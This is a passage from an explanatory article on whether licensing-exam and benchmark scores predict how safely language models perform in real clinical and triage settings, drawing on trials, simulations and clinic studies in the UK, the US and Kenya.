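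The multiple-choice questions, the part most like an AI benchmark, were a weak predictor. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the written decision problems predicted best because of how the examiners designed them. Each of the 36 to 40 problems covers only the steps where a doctor's error could affect the patient. Candidates lose credit for leaving out something necessary or adding something wrong, whereas the marking of o1-preview's management cases in the Boston paper mostly rewarded additions.

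History-taking predicted nothing, which is surprising given how much depends on it in the headache case. The examiners' checklists, used in encounters of 5 or 10 minutes, may be a crude measure of it. A patient whose doctor failed to ask the right question may also never find out, and so never complain. Complaints are themselves a rough guide to harm. None of the 696 complaints led to an immediate loss of licence, and most ended in a warning.

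### Why the forecast works for people

Researchers can't randomly assign doctors high or low scores, so these studies cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of traits that accompany it. Someone who studies hard for an exam may also read a patient's chart twice. This distinction hardly matters for predicting how a doctor will do, but it matters a great deal for a machine, which could have the knowledge without the other traits.

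Suppose that performance in the clinic equals *a* × knowledge + *b* × other abilities, with both measured in standard deviations, and that the two have a correlation of *r* among doctors. A doctor whose knowledge is one standard deviation above average will then, on average, perform better by

*a* + *b* × *r*.

If *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.4 (invented values), the advantage is 0.22, of which 0.12 comes from abilities the exam did not test. A researcher who sees only scores and outcomes would credit all 0.22 to the exam. The value of *r* found in doctors does not apply to a language model, because the model acquired its knowledge differently. The value of *a* may also differ if the model cannot use what it knows when it is needed.

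Among Tamblyn's doctors, multiple-choice scores correlated modestly with the skills the examiners could measure, with *r* at 0.36 for problem-solving, 0.21 for history-taking and physical examination, and 0.10 for communication. The clinical tests were not very reliable, which lowers such correlations, but knowledgeable doctors were clearly not much more likely than others to be good communicators.

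The inference from exam score to practice therefore depends less on the differences between doctors than on the training nearly all of them share. These studies compared only doctors who had been through medical school and supervised training, so a regulator cannot use them to predict how a candidate with an excellent score but no clinical training would perform.

Even among people, differences between high scores may predict little. In Tamblyn's study, complaints against doctors became more common as decision-making scores fell from 600 to 450 (the average was 500), but there was no systematic trend above or below that range. If a model beats the average student by 30 percentage points, most of that lead may not make it any safer.

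### Questions the model has already seen

Licensing boards keep their live exam questions secret because a candidate who has seen them beforehand can pass without understanding the material. AI developers mostly test their models on published questions and train them on internet text where the same questions and answers may appear, a problem called contamination. Chen and colleagues found that 49 of the 56 medical benchmarks they audited included no measures to address it. Benchmark designers could at least add a unique string of characters so that developers can find the benchmark's text and exclude it from training, or use only questions written after a model's training data ends.

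The cleanest way to measure the effect is to write new questions that match the old ones. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, did this for a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

In medicine, too, contamination cannot fully explain high exam scores. GPT-4 did well on the unpublished cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues, and o1 did well on private hospital notes in Boston, so good models can apply medical knowledge to cases they have not seen. But these results do not measure how much of a particular model's exam score comes from memory. A regulator that wanted to rely on a score would therefore have to commission unpublished questions and replace them after each use.

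### When the right answer is missing

Multiple-choice questions also help a model by always including the correct answer among the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when that answer is removed. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked which altered questions still had a valid answer, which left 68. In March and April 2025, the researchers compared each model's results on the original and altered versions, telling every model to reason step by step.

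| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should score about the same on each. They think the drops suggest that the models had partly been matching familiar patterns. They conclude that AI should stay in supporting roles, with human oversight, until its performance holds up in unfamiliar situations.

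That reading is a little hasty, because the altered questions are harder in another way. The wrong options can be partly correct, so a candidate who no longer sees the best answer has to decide whether the second best is good enough, which is harder than recognising the best one. Medical students might also lose marks on the altered questions, but the researchers did not test any. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 68 questions, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

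The size of the drop is still hard to dismiss for the weaker models. Llama 3.3 lost nearly half its correct answers because of a change that would make no difference to a patient. A person using a triage tool may well ask whether her headache is a migraine or a tension headache when it is neither, and a system that favours the options it is given will pick one of them.

Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering. Today's leading models work in a similar way and are much stronger, so they may lose fewer points, but these results don't show whether they do. The test is easy to repeat, and it would be reasonable to require a developer seeking permission for a new model to publish its scores on both versions.

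### Uneven skill

A person's overall exam score is a fair guide to how well they know each topic. A doctor who can manage a complicated stroke can almost certainly read a simple heart tracing. ChatGPT's earliest results varied much more by topic. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* found that it answered 57.7% of 3,000 practice questions for Step 2 CK correctly, but its accuracy ranged from 46.3% on the immune system to 71.7% on the male reproductive system. A companion study on Step 1 questions, *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT’s performance based on specific signaling words and phrases*, found that it scored higher than human users of the same question bank on blood serology (61.1% to 53.8%) but lower on heart tracings (42.9% to 55.6%).

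In early 2023, Victoria Yaneva and colleagues at the NBME, which develops the USMLE, asked ChatGPT each of the exam's public sample questions three times without changing them. It usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark, but on about a fifth of the questions it was right on some attempts and wrong on others. The team warned against treating this as a pass on the real exam, because the sample questions may differ in difficulty from the real ones and don't include Step 3's simulated cases.

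Those tests used a model now more than three years old, and average accuracy has since risen steeply. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4, all released in 2025, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. All but Gemini 2.5 Pro were still significantly worse at questions with images. Gemini's accuracy fell only from 98.4% on easy questions to 93.2% on difficult ones, much as one would expect of a very good student.

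Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, looked for unevenness in a larger group. They gave 71 models 1,100 questions, 100 from each of 11 USMLE topics, and analysed the answers with item response theory, the statistical method behind many human exams. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability in the topic, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *d* is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. This gives more weight to questions that reveal something about a candidate than to questions that nearly everybody gets right.

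The method works only if the questions in a topic measure one ability. Luo and colleagues checked this and discarded the questions that did not fit. They kept 55 to 69 of the 100 questions in most topics, but only 31 in communication skills. A model's mark for communication on an exam like this is therefore a poor measure of any single skill. They also found large differences between topics within the same model that an overall score doesn't show. Some models were about as likely to miss easy questions as hard ones, so their success on the hardest questions is no assurance that they will answer the easy ones correctly.

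Luo and colleagues also provide something close to a test of predictive validity for machines. They ranked the models by accuracy on the exam questions and compared that ranking with rankings from other kinds of evaluation. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings is (1 + tau)/2.

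| Ranking compared with exam accuracy | Models | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 8 | 0.55 | 77% |
| Safety and ethics | 14 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Experts' preferences between answers | 21 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.34 | 67% |
| Summarising notes | 14 | −0.30 | 35% |

If two of the models are picked at random, the one with the better exam score will also be the safer one about three times in four. Exam scores are therefore informative about safety, but far from a guarantee of it. The figures for conversations, notes and summaries come from so few models that chance could account for them. Language models graded several of the other evaluations, including the one for safety, and none of those evaluations measured what happened to a patient. The 71 models also ranged from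 very small to very large, and ranking a weak model below a strong one is easier than separating two leaders that both score 96%.

### Knowledge tests and practice tests

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks published up to August 2025. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and 3 as a mixture. The knowledge tests mainly consist of multiple-choice questions, as in MedQA. The practice tests are more varied:

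- HealthBench has 5,000 simulated health conversations, which it marks against criteria that 262 physicians helped to write.
- MedAgentBench gives a model tasks to carry out in a simulated health record system.
- DiagnosisArena asks for diagnoses in difficult cases.
- A Chinese benchmark, CSEDB, has 2,069 written cases and applies 17 criteria for safety and 13 for effectiveness.

Leading models scored 84% to 90% on USMLE-style knowledge tests. On tests of clinical practice, they scored about 46% on DiagnosisArena, 60% on HealthBench and 70% on MedAgentBench. Gong and colleagues give the range for these practice tests as 45% to 69%. By task, they report scores of 85% to 93% for recalling facts, 50% to 60% for clinical reasoning, 45% to 55% for diagnosis and 40% to 50% for safety. They conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness" and that autonomous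 use is not yet justifiable.

The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size means little because the benchmarks use different scoring rules. The 60% on HealthBench is a share of the available points, while the 90% on MedQA is a share of questions answered correctly. Gong and colleagues could not pool the results for this reason, so each range runs from one published score to another. The ranges are rough even for knowledge tests, since Gong and colleagues also mention that o1-preview scored 96% on MedQA. Newer models will already have exceeded some of these scores.

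A low score on a test of practical skill can also mean that the test is hard. If specialists would correctly diagnose only half the cases in a benchmark, a model that diagnoses 46% is doing quite well. To show that the change from knowledge to practice causes the drop in scores, a researcher needs to test models on the same cases in both forms. Gong and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a complete written case to 62.7% when they had to gather the facts through conversation.

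The safety range is the most worrying. It is a share of criteria or items on tests that deliberately concentrate on hazards such as drug interactions, so it does not mean that models endanger half their patients. It does show that a model can correctly answer nearly all the questions on a medical exam and still fail many checks that the test designers consider essential, which a regulator who saw only the 90% exam score would not suspect.

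### The bar exam and invented cases

Law offers a second example of a high exam score that people took for professional ability. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez, then a researcher at MIT, found in a 2024 paper in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* that this figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Among only those who passed, and so became lawyers, he put it at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

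The correction also matters for medical scores, because a percentile depends on who else took the test. "Better than most candidates" may mean better than a group that includes many people who will never practise. GPT-4 was weakest on the bar exam's essays, which are closer to legal work than the multiple-choice section is.

A more basic problem, invented citations, appeared in court. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief, in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, that relied on six judicial decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. They had filed the brief shortly before the release of GPT-4, the model with the famous exam score, so the case is not evidence about that model. But courts kept encountering invented material after better models came out. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien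 Charlotin listed more than 500 cases in which courts had dealt with it.

That total can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI without such errors. Many entries also involve people who represented themselves. In each case, a person filed the document without looking up the citations, so human review failed as much as the software did.

The cases do show why an exam designed for people can miss a serious fault in a machine. Bar examiners don't need to test whether candidates will invent a precedent and supply a convincing reference for it, because law graduates very rarely do so and those who do can lose their careers. Every professional exam leaves out many such checks, because its designers can take these things for granted in anyone who reaches the exam room. Examiners in medicine, for example, don't check whether a candidate would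 give the same answer tomorrow or would report a blood test that nobody ordered. A language model has to be tested for each of these separately.

### What a high score rules out

A score above 90% on new, unpublished questions would rule out widespread ignorance of textbook medicine. A system without this knowledge could not safely do any broad clinical task, so a regulator could use the exam to reject weak systems before they reached patients. How strong a pass is as evidence of safety depends on how many unsafe systems would fail the exam.

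Suppose developers submit 100 systems for a particular use, and 20 of them are safe. All 20 pass the exam, but so do 72 of the 80 unsafe systems, because their faults have nothing to do with textbook knowledge. The regulator can reject the 8 that fail, knowing they are all unsafe. But only 20 of the 92 that pass are safe, or 22%, compared with 20% of all the systems submitted. If only 8 of the unsafe systems had passed, 20 of the 28 passing systems would be safe, or 71%.

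Medical licensing exams for people can be useful even when most candidates pass, because medical schools have already removed most unsuitable candidates. Language models go through no comparable screening, and nearly all the leading ones now pass. To make the exam informative again, examiners would have to add tests that unsafe systems fail: questions with the right answer missing from the options, repeated questions to check consistency, and penalties for harmful additions to an answer. Even that exam would supply the facts of the case, which a system working alone has to get from the patient.

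## What happens when real patients supply the information

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of whether language models help members of the public judge a medical problem. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom up to two of ten written scenarios each and asked them to imagine being the patient. The conditions ranged from a cold and hay fever to pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Each scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

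They chose the health service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had independently listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full text of the scenarios.

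| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the model users named one, a little under half of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service. Overall, people chose the right service 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

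Choosing the right service matters more to a patient than identifying the condition, although the fall from 95% to 34% in identifying conditions attracts the most attention. A patient who needs a hospital and goes to one has made the right choice even if they are wrong about what they have. The models alone chose the right service only 56% of the time, so even people who had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

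Nobody in the trial was ill. A person with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than someone earning £2.25 for an online study, or might panic and describe it worse. The trial also used common conditions, for which a web search works fairly well, so a model might be more useful to someone with a rare disease.

### How the conversations went wrong

Information was lost in both directions between participants and the model. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant gave more information later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers the model was likely to give.

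The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results with the full text. Many participants then left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

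The models were also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who received the second answer might have died. In a few other conversations, though, the participant noticed the model's mistake and corrected it.

Exam questions would not have revealed these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

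Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real people would do. The researchers had GPT-4o play the participant in 300 conversations, and these simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. Their success at naming conditions in each scenario was also unrelated to that of real participants. The simulation therefore does not meet the standard of Sivanathan and colleagues, who would trust a simulator only if its scores predicted results with real patients.

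### Three steps from 95% to 34%

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to estimate how much each difference between the benchmark and real use contributed to the drop. They started with the models' score on the doctors' scenarios and changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Success rate | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full text, in one message | 95% | |
| Participants' own words, in one message | 83% | 12 |
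| A conversation of several messages | 64% | 19 |
| The participant gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

The first two drops total 31 points and come from task assumptions, which concern the conversation. The last drop comes from an outcome assumption, which is that people will adopt what the model tells them.

The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes, because they affect one another. Suppose the researchers had introduced the conversation first, with doctors still supplying the facts. A doctor's messages leave little to misunderstand, so the success rate might have fallen only to 90% (an invented figure). The conversation would then account for 5 points of the 31-point total drop, and switching to participants' own words would account for the other 26.

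Raman and colleagues point out that the order of the two steps does not change their combined total, but the even split between them holds only if the participant's decision comes last. In that order, people kept 34 of every 64 successes, or about 53%. If people kept the same proportion when a model had the doctors' full text, putting the decision first would cut the success rate from 95% to about 50%. The decision would then account for about 45 points of the gap and the conversation for only about 16. "Half the gap" is therefore only a rough guide to where to look for problems, which is how Raman and colleagues present it.

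An unsupervised system would avoid some of the last drop, because no user chooses between its suggestions. If it orders a scan or issues a prescription itself, the relevant figure in the table is 64%, still 31 points below the benchmark score. Even 64% may overstate how well it would do, because the models only had to name at least one relevant condition and usually suggested more than one, whereas a system that acts has to settle on a course of action. It would also lose the help of users who notice mistakes.

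The benefit is even smaller for triage, because the patient has to act on the system's advice. Correctly telling her to go to hospital doesn't help if she doesn't believe the advice and stays at home.

### Decisions on a fragment of the history

*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026), a preprint by two neurologists at Imperial College London, reports the headache simulation that Sivanathan and colleagues cite. The simulation examined what models recommend when a patient's history is incomplete, as it was for the woman who lifted a suitcase.

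The researchers created 1,000 artificial patients, covering 33 causes of headache or facial pain. A program set each patient's facts according to the official criteria for the diagnosis. A simulated doctor then worked through a script of questions about 40 features of the illness, and a small language model put the patient's answers into words. Some patients were talkative, some were anxious and some spoke limited English. To create gaps in the information, they had the doctor ask only some of the questions, so the shortest transcripts covered 8 of the 40 features.

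GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini read each transcript. They considered a CT scan, an MRI scan and a lumbar puncture, and for each test they could recommend it, advise against it or answer that it was "inappropriate to decide". They also chose how soon the patient needed care. Auger and Scott counted a choice as unsafe if the model sent a patient with a life- or sight-threatening emergency to routine follow-up or told them to manage alone.

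| | GPT-5.2, full history | GPT-5.2, 20% of history | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-5-mini, 20% of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to decide about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Unsafe triage of an emergency | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.2 still gave a firm answer about tests 86% of the time when four-fifths of the history was missing. Its list of possible diagnoses stayed at about 5.3 entries, although a careful doctor with so little information would consider more possibilities. The results for lumbar puncture, which can detect a bleed that a scan has missed, are the most alarming. When the transcripts covered 40% of the features or less, both models advised against the test for every patient whose haemorrhage was at the stage when doctors usually perform it. They did so even when they had listed a haemorrhage as a possibility.

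The simulation is a better test of caution than of questioning, because the models received finished transcripts and could not ask the patient anything. The triage question offered only four levels of urgency, with no option to seek more information first. No doctors did the same task, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models' 42.9%, which is itself uncertain (95% confidence interval 28.6% to 57.1%). The Oxford results also give reason not to assume that artificial patients behave like real ones. Still, a system that decides alone needs to detect when it has too little information, and these models seldom did.

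Studies with other designs support the same conclusion. In 2024 Hager and colleagues tested models on cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Raman and colleagues report that performance was up to 15% lower than on licensing exams. Those models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest. More recently, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models and found that they struggled to list the plausible diagnoses early in a case (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026).

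Liam McCoy led a 2025 study that used script concordance tests. These present a case and a possible diagnosis, add one new fact and ask how much it should raise or lower the probability of that diagnosis. Answers are scored against those of a panel of experienced doctors. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, leading models did worse than attending physicians and were systematically overconfident. They rarely answered that the new fact made no difference. Real patients mention many things that have no bearing on the diagnosis, so a model with this tendency could revise its diagnosis for no good reason.

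### Whether models can learn to ask

A developer can make a model ask more questions. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five AI agents. Agents that conducted a full symptom interview before offering a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than those that let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do.

Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and a panel of clinicians examined 517 of these cases in detail. In a blinded comparison, the AI's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56). Because participants described their own symptoms, the study is closer to real use than the Oxford trial. It is good evidence that how a system interviews people can recover some of what is lost in an ordinary chat.

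The clinicians had to rely on the AI's questions and could not ask their own, which put them at a disadvantage. Participants reported the final diagnoses themselves. Most described everyday symptoms, so the study provides little evidence about rare emergencies. The study scored the AI's diagnosis but did not test whether people then chose the right care.

Asking more questions does not always help. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. A question is useful if its answer could change what happens next. How quickly a headache reached its peak could affect whether a patient is sent to hospital, but whether she has tried a different pillow probably would not. A frightened patient may also give up on an interview that covers everything before it reaches the question that matters.

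### When the patient is wrong

Patients also give false information when they misremember a test result, repeat a friend's mistaken opinion or wrongly insist that it is only stress. Sivanathan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put an invented laboratory value, physical sign or disease in a prompt. Models elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards. On a separate benchmark of 10,932 items, adding a plausible falsehood lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%.

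Both tests used statements designed to mislead, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic. False claims misled models most easily when they were in authoritative medical language, which few patients use unprompted. That may change as more people paste in text from other chatbots.

Training a model to be warm and friendly may make the problem worse. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which such training increased errors and made models more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief, especially if the user was upset. A model trained this way may therefore be more likely to agree with a patient who writes that she is frightened but sure her symptoms are nothing serious.

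### Tests of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it, as Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and produced 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to assign each of the 960 versions one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

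The most widely reported result was that the system under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That percentage comes from 64 responses about only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 other responses, about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the system never under-triaged. It therefore handled textbook emergencies well but made mistakes when the danger lay in how the illness might develop. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 65% to a doctor but none to the emergency department.

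False reassurance affected recommendations in borderline cases, where doctors considered either of two neighbouring levels acceptable. The recommendation changed in 13.3% of these cases when a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all recommendations stayed within the acceptable range, so this weakness did limited harm.

A failure involving suicidal thoughts is harder to excuse. For one patient, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, even though those results have no bearing on whether someone with suicidal thoughts needs help.

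Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, dispute the 52% figure. They point out that the test resembled an exam, because ChatGPT Health had to answer with a letter from A to D, rely only on the message and ask no questions. They gave one standard version of each of the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. Across all the cases, the models' answers to the original prompt were within the acceptable range 82% of the time, compared with 80% for ChatGPT Health. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases behind the 52% figure.

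| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |

The same models could therefore look fairly safe or quite dangerous depending on how the researchers collected the answer. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. The graders had to reduce this advice to one letter and chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two answers to the emergency cases considered them safe and doubted that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

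This is a convincing reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. On the standard versions alone, it missed one in four, from a sample too small to compare with the newer models' 17%. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they caution against treating their results as proof that any model is safe.

Their free-text answers also show why a model that gives good advice may not be ready to decide alone. About 60% made the advice to seek urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. This is sensible, but it leaves part of the decision to the patient, who has to own a ketone meter, use it correctly and act on the reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to include scripted answers to the model's questions, so that researchers can score how it uses the replies.

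### Whether newer models close the gap

The three models in the Oxford trial are all more than two years old. Current systems might well do better, and on written cases they often do. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable triage recommendation in 89% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82% and Grok 4.1 in 75%. In high-risk cases, with 50 responses from each model, they under-triaged 8%, 16% and 22% respectively. The 8% rate is encouraging for an adviser, but a system acting alone at that rate would send about one high-risk patient in twelve to care that was not urgent enough.

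The three steps in Raman and colleagues' analysis may not improve at the same rate. Patients' wording seems to matter less than it did. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote the cases in a patient's style and asked the models to answer with a letter, the newer models scored 84%, slightly above their 82% on the original text. However, the rewritten cases kept every fact, while people in the Oxford trial left facts out. The headache simulation suggests that missing facts remain a serious problem. GPT-5.2 was excellent with full histories but made unsafe recommendations in 43% of emergencies when most of the history was missing.

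Structured interviews like those in *SymptomAI* could reduce the loss during the conversation. Neither that study nor the tests on written cases measured whether people then make better choices. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users will benefit or the gap will grow.

A developer could find out fairly cheaply by repeating the Oxford trial with its own system. One group of participants could use the system as an adviser, a second could let it interview them and make the decision, and a control group could use a search engine. Data collection for the original trial took under eight weeks, and its 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total.

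## What studies in working clinics have found

The volunteers in the Oxford trial were pretending to be ill, but other researchers have tested language models with real patients in Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. A clinician nearly always made the final decision in these studies, so they are indirect evidence about how an AI system would perform unsupervised. They do show how often a system gives dangerous advice in ordinary practice, how often clinicians catch it and whether patients end up better off.

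The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of study and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. In all three published studies of the tool, officers were free to ignore its advice.

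### Harmful advice in sixteen Kenyan clinics

The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked back at its use in 16 clinics between July and September 2024. Officers had used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these, all cases where the officer had asked for the most comprehensive kind of feedback. They assessed the officer's original notes, the advice and the final notes.

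The advice fully or mostly matched local guidelines in 99% of cases. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug or the omission of an important possible diagnosis. They considered the danger major in 37 cases and minor in 78. Only 14 responses failed to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses fully or mostly matched them.

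Officers included all or part of the harmful advice in their final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), as automation bias would predict. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result, but 67 cases are too few to show that following such advice is safe, especially as the reviewers considered most of the harmful recommendations a minor danger.

The officers also made many mistakes. The reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the original notes, and in 9% they thought the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. The tool's advice helped officers remove a risk in 118 consultations, while they followed a harmful recommendation in 67. But those 118 were only about a fifth of the consultations that had a risk to remove. The officers changed nothing in 62% of all consultations.

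Comparing the tool's 7.8% with the officers' 37% is unfair to the officers and doesn't show that the AI should decide. The officers had questioned and examined the patient, while the tool worked from their notes. They may also not have finished those notes when they asked for advice.

### A redesigned tool and fewer errors in the notes

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and checks each part of the record as the officer completes it. A green tick means the tool found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to read. A red warning opens on the screen, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

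Penda and OpenAI, which paid for the research, studied this version together. Penda randomly chose half the officers at each of 15 clinics to use it from late January to mid-April (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The two groups handled 39,579 visits (the paper's abstract gives 39,849). The study left out telemedicine, dental visits, routine baby checks and patients who had not agreed to the use of their data.

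A panel of 108 doctors selected by OpenAI rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. For every 18 visits with the tool, there was about one fewer visit with a diagnostic error.

These figures imply that officers without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high starting rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the apparent benefit. The doctors also often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

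The doctors saw only the notes, and fuller notes can make care look better even when the patient receives the same treatment. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote a median of about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others.

Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit, but more than 60% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of how well they were treated. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had come to the clinic expecting a drug.

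The tool's effect depended heavily on whether officers paid attention to it. At first, they left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who could not see the warnings. Penda then coached them and showed each officer how they compared with colleagues, and the rate fell to 20%. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%. This suggests that officers were learning from the tool, unlike the Polish endoscopists who seemed to lose skill. However, the officers may partly have learned what to write to avoid a warning.

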